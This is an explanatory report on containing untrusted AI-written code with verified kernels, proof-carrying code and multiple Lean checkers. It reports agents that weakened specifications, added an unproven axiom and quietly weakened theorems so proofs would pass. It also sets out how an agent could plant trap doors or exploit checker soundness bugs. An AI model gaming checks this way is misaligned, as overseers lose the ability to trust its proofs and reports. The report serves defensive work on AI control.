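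Designers can also make a kernel easier to verify by changing its interface. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) did this in *Hyperkernel*, starting from a teaching system modelled on Unix. When a Unix program asks for a second handle on an open file, it receives the lowest unused number, so the kernel may have to search a long table. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the number and the kernel only checks whether it is free. Because the researchers removed all unbounded searches, an automatic solver could check all 50 of the kernel's entry points in about 15 minutes. The checks do not cover start-up or some assembly code, and the kernel runs on only one processor core.

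### What the proofs assume

The theorems hold only if their assumptions do. The seL4 Foundation lists the main ones:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and leave it in a correct initial state.
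- Devices with direct memory access are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The foundation knows that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

The proof about the kernel's use of virtual memory (the hardware mechanism that keeps programs' memory apart) also relies partly on people correctly listing every necessary condition.

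Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw that let a process crash the kernel by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer in use. The flaw affected every earlier version on some 32-bit Arm processors. Even verified configurations were affected, because the proof assumed that cache operations were safe. To trigger the flaw, a process needed the right to map and unmap memory. Two common toolkits for building seL4 systems do not give their components that right, so a hostile driver in such a system could not have crashed the kernel this way.

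Code outside the proofs has had worse flaws. The same release fixed one on x86 processors that let a hostile virtual machine and the program managing it run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes an earlier release, which fixed a bug in x86 virtualisation code that could crash the kernel and had been present since version 4.0.0. The foundation had not verified either configuration.

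Anyone who relies on seL4 therefore has to check which theorems apply to their exact hardware and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer results from Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs.

| Configuration | Theorems as of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, one older board | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, match between C and binary, set-up of the first processes |
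| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time scheduling | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness, except for an optimised path for common messages |
| Any processor with the kernel running on several cores | None |

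The confidentiality theorem for 64-bit Arm dates only from August 2026, and the real-time result from June. Proofcraft is working on a design that would run a separate copy of seL4 on each core. For now, a company cannot put seL4 on an ordinary many-core x86 server and claim that the security theorems apply. It could put the key store on a small, separate Arm or RISC-V computer with one active core. This would also keep the key store off the hardware that runs the server's other software.

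### An AI-written driver beside a key store

Suppose an AI agent writes the network driver for that small computer, and nobody checks its code. The driver handles every packet that enters or leaves the machine. On Linux, a trap door in the driver could read the key directly from memory, but on seL4 the designers can keep the driver outside the trusted base for the key's secrecy.

They divide the software into three processes. The driver moves packets between the card and a shared area of memory. The network software turns packets into messages and passes them to the key store. The key store checks that a message carries valid approvals, signs the hash, and returns the signature. The driver has no access capability for the key store's memory and no direct channel to the key store. A hostile driver can drop, delay or alter packets, or send copies elsewhere. It cannot read the key, provided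 that all of the following conditions hold.

*The configuration matches the design.* The initial process must give the driver only the access capabilities in the design. On the older 32-bit Arm board, a theorem also covers this set-up. Elsewhere, the set-up code is in the trusted base and people have to review it.

*The card cannot reach the key.* This is the hardest condition for a network driver to meet, because nearly every fast card uses direct memory access. The seL4 Foundation says that drivers for such devices must be formally verified if the kernel's proof is to carry over. Heiser describes a more convenient method using an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts each device to certain areas of memory. With a working IOMMU, even a hostile driver could direct the card only to the packet area. But the seL4 Foundation says that none of its verified configurations takes the IOMMU into account,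 so designers who use one add the hardware and its setup code to the trusted base.

They could also prevent the agent's driver from setting addresses on the card directly. A small trusted component would receive each address from the driver and pass it to the card only if it lay within the packet area. People would have to verify the component, but it could be much shorter than the driver. The check would slow each transfer a little, and the component would have to control every register that could start a transfer.

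The kernel stops other processes from reading the key store's memory, but it cannot stop the key store from sending too much of its own memory in a reply. Somebody therefore has to check that the key store's code withstands hostile messages, which is feasible if the code only checks approvals and signs fixed-length hashes.

*Timing does not reveal the key.* If signing takes longer for some keys than for others, a driver on the same processor may learn something about the key by measuring delays. Programmers can write signing code whose running time does not depend on the key. Sison (2026) reports progress on extending seL4's proofs to timing, but also cites earlier tests in which some processors had no way to clear all the internal state that processes share.

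*The driver cannot change the hardware.* The touchscreen flaw also applies here. If the driver can reach a bus that leads to the machine's firmware, it can replace code that runs before seL4 starts.

The driver remains in the trusted base for availability, because a hostile network driver may prevent the machine from answering anyone. Whether it is also in the base for the integrity policy, under which the service signs only approved releases, depends on how approvals are authenticated. If each approval carries its approver's signature over the exact hash of the release, the driver cannot forge or alter one. But if the key store accepts any message labeled as coming from the approval checker, the driver can send a false message and get malware signed without seeing the key.

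### Attacks on seL4

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has promoted verified software in aircraft and vehicles, including through its HACMS programme. Researchers who had worked on seL4's original proofs contributed to that programme. In 2021, DARPA invited attendees at the hacking conference DEF CON to take control of a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of security against a stronger attacker. James Anderson observed in 1972 that a failed attempt to break into a system leaves its security unknown. The DEF CON attackers also didn't have months to work or the AI tools of 2026.

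A more recent search used better tools, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues fixed in version 17.0.0 in late 2026. The issues were in unverified configurations and in parts of verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. This is consistent with the proofs being sound, but the search concentrated on unproved code, so it did not test proved and unproved code equally. Designers can also use this result to decide where to direct their own reviews. The boot code and assembly come to fewer than two thousand lines, which people can examine line by line.

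### What it costs

To use a service in a monolithic system, an application enters the kernel and returns, but in a microkernel system the processor also has to switch to the process that provides the service and back again. Early microkernels did this so slowly that the approach got a bad reputation, and Biggs and colleagues mention an IBM operating system whose failure cost $2 billion. On later microkernels, including some related to seL4, a message and its reply take around 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond.

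Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimates the processor time spent switching between processes on a busy system where applications make 61,000 operating system requests per second. If each request needs two round trips between processes, at 1,000 cycles per round trip, the switching takes 122 million cycles per second, or about 4% of a 3 GHz core. This figure is calculated, not measured, and a training cluster's network could generate far more requests.

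Enforcing confidentiality also reduces performance. seL4's confidentiality theorem applies only if the designers give each group of processes fixed slices of processor time, so that one group cannot learn about another from how long it waits. Until June 2026, they had to use one fixed timetable for the system's whole life. Proofcraft has since verified a version that can change timetables, for example after start-up.

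The engineering cost is harder to estimate. microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018) estimates that seL4 cost two to three times as much as a similar system with conventional quality control. Heiser says it cost no more than conventional code built to high-assurance standards. Both can be true because high-assurance development is itself expensive. Few companies would have to pay for the kernel proof again, because the code and proofs are free to use. A company would have to pay for a new proof if it changed the kernel, and for any services it needed on top of the kernel.

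Those services have been the main obstacle to adoption. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and says that most successful projects either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of his university. Newer operating systems built on seL4 make the work easier. A second-year student wrote the Ethernet driver for one of them, LionsOS, in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside its own virtual machine, though more slowly. Most LionsOS components have fewer than 500 lines, and early experiments suggest that automatic tools can verify components of that size one at a time. Heiser expects LionsOS to be fully verified in 2027.

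## Can code written by an AI be accepted on the strength of a proof?

A company that adopts seL4 gets a kernel that already has proofs. The company still needs a key store, drivers and urgent patches, and agents can write that code faster than people can review it. If each piece of agent-written code came with a formal proof that it meets its specification, the company could use a small proof checker to decide whether to accept the code, and the agent could stay outside the trusted base.

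Accepting AI-written code on the strength of a proof is feasible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Finding the right steps can take years, but the checker can be a short program because it only has to confirm that every step obeys the rules. It doesn't matter who found the proof or how.

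### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, after earlier work with Peter Lee, George Necula proposed using this asymmetry to run untrusted programs. As Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code*, the party that receives a program can check it quickly and easily. The party that wrote it does the hard work:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory a program may read.
2. The producer writes a program and derives from it a logical statement that is true only if the program obeys the policy. Logicians call this a verification condition.
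3. The producer finds a proof of the statement and sends it along with the program.
4. The consumer derives the statement again from the program it received, and runs the proof checker. If the checker accepts the proof, the consumer runs the program.

The consumer needs no signature from the producer. If an attacker alters the program in transit, the consumer will usually derive a different statement to be proved, and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. An early use was network packet filters, which are small programs that run inside a kernel. They could run faster than filters made by other methods because the kernel did not have to check their memory accesses at run time.

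In a small example from the signing service, the key store holds 16 approval records, numbered 0 to 15, and the private key sits in memory just after them. An agent writes the routine that fetches record *i*. Because *i* arrives over the network, it can be any 32-bit integer.

```
fetch(i):
    if i < 0 or i > 15: refuse
    return record[i]
```

The policy is that the routine may read only the 16 records. It reads memory only when the test on its first line fails, so the verification condition is:

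for every *i*, if not (*i* < 0 or *i* > 15), then 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 15

The proof is short. If neither part of the "or" holds, then *i* is not less than 0, so *i* ≥ 0. It is also not greater than 15, so *i* ≤ 15. The checker verifies that each step follows a rule of logic or arithmetic and accepts the proof.

Suppose the agent adds a trap door, a line that returns `record[i]` without checking that *i* is in bounds when *i* is 1,913,024,877. A random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting that number. But the verification condition now also requires 1,913,024,877 to be at most 15, which is false, so the agent cannot produce a valid proof however well it hides the line.

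The policy covers only which memory the routine reads, so a routine that always returned record 0 would satisfy it. A consumer who needs the right record has to require more, for example that the routine return record *i* when *i* is between 0 and 15 and a refusal otherwise. The consumer must still trust the hardware, the program that derives the condition, and the proof checker, which can have bugs.

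### Agents prove a whole kernel

The effort of writing proofs long kept this method from spreading. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe using AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code, to write a proof about an entire operating system kernel.

The kernel is xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions. Unlike seL4, it is monolithic. It also runs on several cores at once and lets the disk write directly to memory, neither of which seL4's proofs cover. Its developers did not design it for verification.

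A proof about a running kernel needs a mathematical description of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from a formal model of the RISC-V processor that the organisation behind RISC-V has adopted, written in a language called Sail. The model divides each instruction into smaller steps, such as fetching the instruction and translating the memory addresses it uses. They added shared memory, a disk controller, a console, interrupts and power failures. In the extended model, any of eight cores or any device may take the next step.

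On a real machine, one core may briefly read an old value from shared memory after another core has written a new one. To account for this, the model keeps all writes in a log, with a marker for each core. A read may return the value as it stood at any point from the core's marker onwards, but a core always gets its own latest writes and never reads an older value from a location than one it has already read there. Certain instructions move the marker forward, so that later reads return more recent values.

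No proof could check all the possible orderings one at a time. The proof instead uses concurrent separation logic, in which code may touch a memory location only if its proof "owns" that location. Suppose two cores each add one to a shared counter by loading it, adding one and storing the result. If they overlap, one addition can be lost. In the logic, a lock holds ownership of the counter. Code receives ownership when it acquires the lock and must return it on release. No other core can own the counter in between, so the proof can treat the load, the addition and the store as if nothing else were running. A general theorem then combines the proofs of individual functions into one that covers every ordering.

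### What the theorem covers

The main theorem is about the bytes of the kernel's binary and the initial contents of the disk. If the machine starts with those bytes, the kernel's internal rules hold in every execution that the hardware model allows. Therefore, no ordinary program can corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent no matter when the power fails.

Agents also proved the shell and several other user programs correct, which let the authors state a theorem about what appears on the console. The table adapts examples from Kaashoek and Zeldovich.

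| What the user types | What may appear |
|---|---|
| `echo foo` | `foo`, or one of a few listed errors, but never `bar` |
| `echo again > f`, then, after a restart, `cat f \| grep a` | `again`, or a listed error |
| `seccomp xx`, which runs the unverified program `xx` in a sandbox | Anything until the next restart, then normal behaviour |
| `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell | Anything, even after a restart |

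The kernel stays intact in all four cases. The `seccomp` case is the most relevant to code from an untrusted agent. The sandbox stops the program from opening or deleting files and from killing other programs, so it cannot change any file except through access it inherits. The program can still write to the console, and could print a fake shell prompt, so the theorem does not cover the console until the machine restarts.

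Because the theorem is about the binary, the compiler is outside the trusted base. If a compiler inserted a backdoor that let a program overwrite the kernel's memory, the backdoor would be in the binary and the proof would fail. Kaashoek and Zeldovich never reason about the C code, so they don't need the tools that connect seL4's proof to its binary. They still trust the proof checker of the proof system Rocq, the hardware model, the tool that translates its Sail part into Rocq, and a Python script that copies the binary's bytes into a Rocq file.

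The drawback is that almost any change to the source moves addresses throughout the binary and breaks the proofs that mention them. Of the 26 updates to a new version of xv6, 25 could be timed. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts from a person. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the new version also changed a specification.

With times like these, a company could accept an urgent patch from an agent within hours if the patch leaves the specification unchanged, and no reviewer would have to look for a backdoor that violates the specification. A patch that changes the specification still needs human attention.

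### Effort and bugs

The project took 102 days, including building the framework. The whole development has about 1.6 million lines, of which tools generated 331,166 and agents wrote the rest. The kernel-specific part has about 109 lines for each line of kernel code, compared with about 23 in seL4's original proof. The ratio is higher partly because the agents wrote long, specialised proofs that Rocq could check faster than short ones that rely on automatic search.

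Agents ran for 2,153 hours in total, including time spent waiting for Rocq. Building and checking everything takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. The authors paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions and also rented several cloud machines. Because the subscriptions have a flat price, the amount paid does not measure how much computing the provider supplied. The agents processed 174 billion tokens (pieces of text) of input, though nearly all of it came from a cache.

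The work exposed 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in the text-search program `grep`, one in the Sail model of the processor and one in a tool that translates that model for another proof system, Lean. Several could have affected security:

- After loading a new program, the kernel did not clear the processor's store of recently used instructions. A core could therefore run leftover instructions from an earlier program.
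- A user could create so many links to one file that the link counter overflowed. Deleting a link then crashed the kernel.
- In the Sail model, one core could accidentally restore an entry in the page tables (which control access to memory) after another core had removed it. The model's developers agreed that this was a real error.

The ownership rules exposed some bugs directly. One function changed the record of a process's parent while holding the wrong lock, and it could not be proved correct because the record belonged to a different lock. The agents had also proved two ways of writing to the console correct separately, but the proofs could not be combined because each required ownership of the same device. Running both at once could have overflowed the device's buffer.

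### What people had to design

The agents had expert guidance. Kaashoek helped write xv6, and both authors had worked on verified file systems for years. They typed 6,058 prompts, totaling about three times the length of their paper. Most were short requests to finish a particular proof, but in the longest they told the agents which abstractions to use.

Agents were poor at inventing abstractions. For the file system, they wrote specifications about individual disk blocks, which became too long and fragile to use. The authors made them describe files and directories instead, and the agents could then finish the proofs. The authors also had to decide which lock or function should own which data.

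When an agent lacked a good plan, it often kept adding lemmas and cases for days without getting closer to a proof. The authors usually stopped it, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. In one case, an agent had spent about two days revising a flawed plan. The authors had two other agents review the plan, and after about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the original agent completed the task in about two hours.

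Some failures would have been dangerous if nobody had caught them. One agent could not prove a function correct because the function had a bug. Without noticing the bug, the agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Rocq can list every axiom behind a theorem, and the project's automatic checks report that list. Early in the project, agents also weakened specifications to make proofs easier, so the authors put each function's specification and proof in separate files to make clear which files agents should leave alone.

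People do not have to trust most intermediate specifications. If an agent makes the specification of a disk function too weak, the proof of some function that relies on it will fail, and so will the proof of the final theorem. People still have to read the final theorem and the definitions it depends on; a draft theorem about crashes, for example, turned out to be vacuous.

### What the theorem leaves out

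The theorem restricts what the system may do but does not require it to do anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. For this reason, xv6 was run to confirm that it produces output, but liveness, meaning that every program eventually makes progress, has not been proved.

xv6's theorem also does not show that one program cannot learn another's data. For the signing service, it would support a proof about integrity, but would not establish that the private key stays secret or that an approved release gets its signature within an hour. seL4's confidentiality theorem does address the key's secrecy, except for leaks through timing.

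The hardware model is another limit. It allows less reordering of memory operations than the RISC-V standard does, so the theorem does not cover every chip that follows the standard. The authors ran 77 tests to compare the model with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor, though not every test could run on all three. They found 35 differences. Many were harmless, but the emulator's disk could complete requests out of order and the model's could not, so the authors corrected the model and had to revise the driver's proof. Other tests might find more differences.

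### AI proofs for seL4

Other researchers have tested AI on theorems that people had already proved about seL4. The first system in the table is AutoReal-Prover, the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained. The second combines a similarly small model with a search procedure and comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026).

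| | AutoReal-Prover | Model with search |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 660 theorems, from one important file in each of seL4's ten proof categories | About 2,800 theorems kept out of the training data |
| Theorems proved | 341 (51.67%) | 2,167 (77.6%) |
| What counted as success | Isabelle, seL4's proof system, accepted at least one of up to 256 complete attempts | Isabelle accepted a complete proof that the search built step by step |
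| Help | The definitions and lemmas that the human proof used | Conventional automatic provers, when the search stalled |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because AutoReal-Prover had a different test set and was given the lemmas it needed, which spared it a large part of a proof engineer's work. Its success rate fell to 37.12% with five attempts per theorem, and it proved only 28.26% of the theorems in the category that connects the specification to the C code. *PROMISE* (2026) uses a stricter criterion for its set of 223 seL4 theorems and counts a proof only if the whole theory that contains it still builds afterwards.

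The 77.6% figure also makes the task look closer to done than it is. Many seL4 theorems have very short proofs, and the best conventional prover solved 40.3% without a language model. For theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines, He and colleagues report a success rate of about 20%. The theorems their system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test set. A kernel's proof needs every essential theorem, so whether it gets finished depends on the hardest ones.

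On the other hand, both systems use models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The xv6 agents had to do more than either system, since they wrote most of the lemmas and intermediate specifications as well as the proofs. They could also run the proof checker, read its errors and try again for hours. The seL4 percentages are therefore weak evidence of what a leading model could do with the same tools.

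### Specifications without proofs

Agents can also write a system from a detailed specification without proving anything. In *OSFoundry*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents turn xv6 into about 8,000 lines of structured specification, which a developer checked. An agent then used the specification to write a new system of about 13,000 lines of C. The system booted and passed all 70 of xv6's functional tests. A language model compared each of the 259 modules with the original code and judged them all equivalent.

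This is good evidence that the system works in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that it is secure. All 70 tests would probably miss a trap door that opens on one rare input. The language model might detect it, but relying on the model for this would put it inside the trusted base. Equivalence to xv6 is also an imperfect standard. If xv6 still contained any of the ten kernel bugs that Kaashoek and Zeldovich found, a faithful copy would contain them too.

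The OSFoundry team also tested its agents on 11 recent Linux bug fixes. The agents got nine right, and a general-purpose coding agent got five. In one of the two failures, the code had to reject disk records whose name did not start immediately after the header, but it only checked that the name started somewhere within the record. This check prevented reads outside the record, but the code could still read a name from the wrong place. A proof would not have caught the error if the agents had put the same weak condition into the formal specification.

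Tests and reviews take less effort than proofs and allow faster changes. OSFoundry's agents later added a graphical interface and made one operation up to 4.41 times as fast. Tests and reviews are a sensible substitute for proofs in code outside the trusted base, such as the signing service's status page.

### Will verification become ordinary?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argues that companies have avoided it because, for most systems, bugs cost less than proofs. seL4's original proof, for example, took about half a person-day per line of code. If agents write the proofs, the price falls, and any invalid proofs they invent do little harm because the checker rejects them. Kleppmann suspects that the main obstacle will soon be cultural rather than technical.

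Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, makes a similar case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He wants engineers to rebuild cryptography, databases and other basic software with proofs, so that anyone who uses these components inherits their guarantees. His main example is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that Claude wrote in Lean with little human guidance. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte and at every compression level. The proof covers the Lean version, not the C library that most systems run. De Moura acknowledges a gap between this result and a verified software stack, but says that work on one is already beginning.

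Other results also suggest that proofs are getting quicker to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that an agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about four days. The post's author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. However, the agent had that earlier proof as a model, and the author warns that agents sometimes weaken a theorem without telling anyone.

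The xv6 project supports Kleppmann's claim about the effort verification takes. Even if both authors worked on all 102 days, they spent about 0.03 person-days per line of code, roughly a sixteenth of his figure for seL4. The two projects proved different things, so the comparison is rough.

It gives less support to de Moura's view that the barrier is now the proof platform rather than the AI's ability. After the Rocq proof was finished, an agent moved the whole development to Lean with some supervision. The Lean version was about half as long, and Lean checked it about five times as fast. But when one author switched the project to Lean, the other barely noticed a difference apart from the speed, because their discussions with the agents were about design. The design problems that had delayed the agents would have existed on either platform.

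Nobody has yet shown how much effort this method takes for a much larger system, but a rough calculation gives a range. The low figures in the table below are for effort that grows in proportion to the amount of code. The high figures are for effort that grows with the square of the amount of code, as Heiser found for proofs written by hand. The table counts both xv6 authors as working full time.

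| System | Lines of code | Agent subscriptions | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | 6,657 | $3,000 | 0.56 person-years |
| Ten times as large | 67,000 | $30,000 to $300,000 | 5.6 to 56 person-years |
| Linux | 40,000,000 | $18 million to $108 billion | 3,400 to 20 million person-years |

These figures may be too high, because models are improving and about 265,000 lines of the xv6 development could be reused for another RISC-V kernel. They may also be too low, because Linux runs on many kinds of hardware and its parts interact in far more complicated ways.

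Whatever the size of the trusted base, expert time is a larger obstacle than the agents' fees. A company could easily afford $300,000 to prove a trusted base ten times as large as xv6, but might struggle to find people to do 56 years of design work. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. Agents reduce the need for such people, but the xv6 project still needed people who could tell when an agent had chosen the wrong abstraction.

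The numbers are much more favourable for the signing service. With its key store on seL4, the company has to prove the correctness of a program that checks approvals and signs hashes. That program could be shorter than xv6 and would not need a file system or several cores.

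## What happens if the proof checker has a bug?

If a company accepts an agent's code because it comes with a proof, the proof checker is part of the company's trusted base. A soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a false statement, could let a backdoor through.

One soundness bug can defeat every specification, because in the logics that proof checkers use, anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that gets a contradiction past the checker can then "prove" that 1,913,024,877 is at most 15, so the trap door in the record-fetching routine passes. The agent can do the same with any other program that the company accepts because that checker approved its proof.

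A bug in the checker mattered less when people wrote the proofs. They wanted their theorems to be true, and an accidental mistake was unlikely to trigger an obscure bug in exactly the way needed to make the checker accept the theorem. An agent that wants to plant a backdoor has a strong reason to search for such a bug. An agent with no such plan might also search for one if its developers trained it by rewarding proofs that pass the checker, because exploiting a bug can be easier than finding a proof.

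The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which are attempts at a valid proof that may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious to set how carefully they should be checked, without making a finding about what models intend. An earlier edition reserved the strictest check for cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. The current edition adds "unaligned AI" to the list.

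The distinction matters in Lean because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. Authors use them to build proofs automatically and define notation, but a malicious author can also use them to alter files on the user's machine or change what the text of a theorem means.

### The bugs of 2026

In 2026, a researcher using Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, the proof system used to prove the xv6 theorem. These bugs do not make the theorem false, but anyone who distrusts the agents that wrote its proof has a reason to recheck the proof with a repaired version of Rocq.

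Lean then had two emergency releases in one week of July. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The official checker failed to reject undefined variables in one kind of definition, so a metaprogram could make it accept any statement as a theorem. According to the release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the checker, where it would already have had more direct ways to get a false theorem accepted.

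The second bug became public through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

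*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to a missing check. (Lean's developers call a proof checker a kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system kernel.) When the official checker translated certain data types into a simpler form, it dropped unused parameters without checking them. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

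The disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. That copy lacked a different check, a bug that Jeremy Chen had reported and that was already fixed in the current version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

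More soundness bugs were fixed in August. The release notes for version 4.33.0 list three (Lean, 2026), and those for version 4.33.1 describe others (Lean, 2026). The table shows the faults that the release notes describe in the most detail. Comparator, in the first row, is Lean's strictest checking tool.

| Fixed in | Class of fault | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Missing check for undefined variables | Comparator |
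| 4.32.2, 28 July | Missing check on unused parameters | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Stored results of earlier comparisons could change the result of a later one | Nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Failure to recognise a malformed expression, which switched off a later check | Probably the checker Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |

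Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the comparison bug after finding it with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then built two different exploits for it.

These episodes show that current models can find bugs in Lean, which is what matters for deciding whether an agent belongs in the trusted base. They don't show that agents exploit these bugs unprompted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

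### Lean's ladder of checks

The Lean manual describes four checks of increasing strictness.

The weakest assurance is a pair of blue check marks that the editor displays beside a theorem. They mean that the official checker has accepted a proof, given everything the file imports. The user still has to trust that whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest and finished their proofs. A library can contain the placeholder `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof, and theorems that rely on it still get check marks.

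Next, the user can print the axioms behind a theorem. Lean's logic has three standard ones, and any others are a warning sign. This check exposes unfinished proofs and would expose an axiom like the one an agent slipped into the xv6 project. It also catches the joke proof in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits. The proof uses a function for cutting up text that gives one answer by its logical definition and another when Lean runs the compiled version. Any theorem follows from that contradiction. Lean displays check marks for the proof, but the list of axioms includes an extra one for trusting the compiled code. Printing the axioms still relies on the honesty of library authors, because a metaprogram can add a theorem without sending it to the checker.

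To catch that, the tool lean4checker reads the stored proofs after the build and runs them through the official checker again. The user then has to trust only that whoever wrote the proofs is not "very cunningly malicious", in the manual's words. The tool assumes that the stored files have a valid structure, but an attacker can create files that don't. And if a metaprogram took over the machine during the build, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

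The top rung is Comparator. The user writes a challenge file that contains the theorem without its proof, and the agent submits a solution file. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the tool then works as follows:

1. It builds both files inside a sandbox that restricts where the build can write.
2. It exports the resulting definitions and proofs to a plain data format, which contains no code to run.
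3. It confirms that the theorem in the solution is the same as the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Outside the sandbox, it runs the exported proof through the official checker and any others that the user has chosen.

Comparator removes the agent's control over how Lean interprets the theorem. The user must still trust Lean's logic, Comparator's own code, the sandbox and at least one of the checkers. The user must also have written the right theorem in the challenge file, since a correct proof of the wrong statement passes every check. Some of these conditions are easy to break by accident. For example, if the user compiled the solution before running Comparator, a metaprogram may already have altered the challenge file.

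The sandbox is especially suspect because it depends on the operating system, usually Linux, which has many exploitable flaws, as OpenAI's agents showed. A company could avoid relying on the sandbox by building the solution on one machine and copying only the exported data to another, which holds the challenge file and runs the checkers. An agent that took over the first machine could send any data it liked, but the data would still have to pass the checkers.

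Many people do not check proofs this thoroughly. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that readers need to run tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for that release. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wants every user to run outside checks routinely. Since version 4.35.0, users have been able to recheck a project with five different checkers by running one command.

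### Are five checkers better than one?

Suppose a false proof has probability *p* of passing any one checker, and the checkers fail independently. It then passes all *n* checkers with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, two checkers reduce the risk to one in ten thousand, and five reduce it to one in ten billion.

The calculation holds only if failures are independent, an assumption John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs were individually quite reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different students made mistakes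 on the same ones.

A slightly better model adds a probability *c* that the false proof exploits a mistake common to all the checkers. The chance that the proof passes all *n* checkers is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ. The table uses 1% for *p* and an illustrative 0.1% for *c*.

| Number of checkers | Chance of passing all, if independent | Chance with a possible shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
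| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.1000% |

The second checker helps a lot, and after that the shared mistake accounts for nearly all the risk.

Lean's checkers do share mistakes. Both nanoda and the official checker contained the August bug. Lean4Lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, had the Collatz bug because he had copied that part of its design from the official checker. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of 36 checkers. In November 2026, nine of them accepted at least one of its 97 invalid proofs, and six of those nine accepted the same one. However, at least two of the six come from the same project, and several entries in the Arena are experiments that nobody would use for security. The official checker and nanoda accepted none of the invalid proofs, though the suite includes tests for bugs that their developers already knew about.

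Both formulas also assume that the false proof is drawn at random, but an attacker designs it. The Collatz disproof combined two unrelated bugs, one for each checker. If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a usable bug in each of five checkers, and can combine the bugs in one proof, the chance of fooling all five is about 3%, which is much lower than 50% but much higher than one in ten billion.

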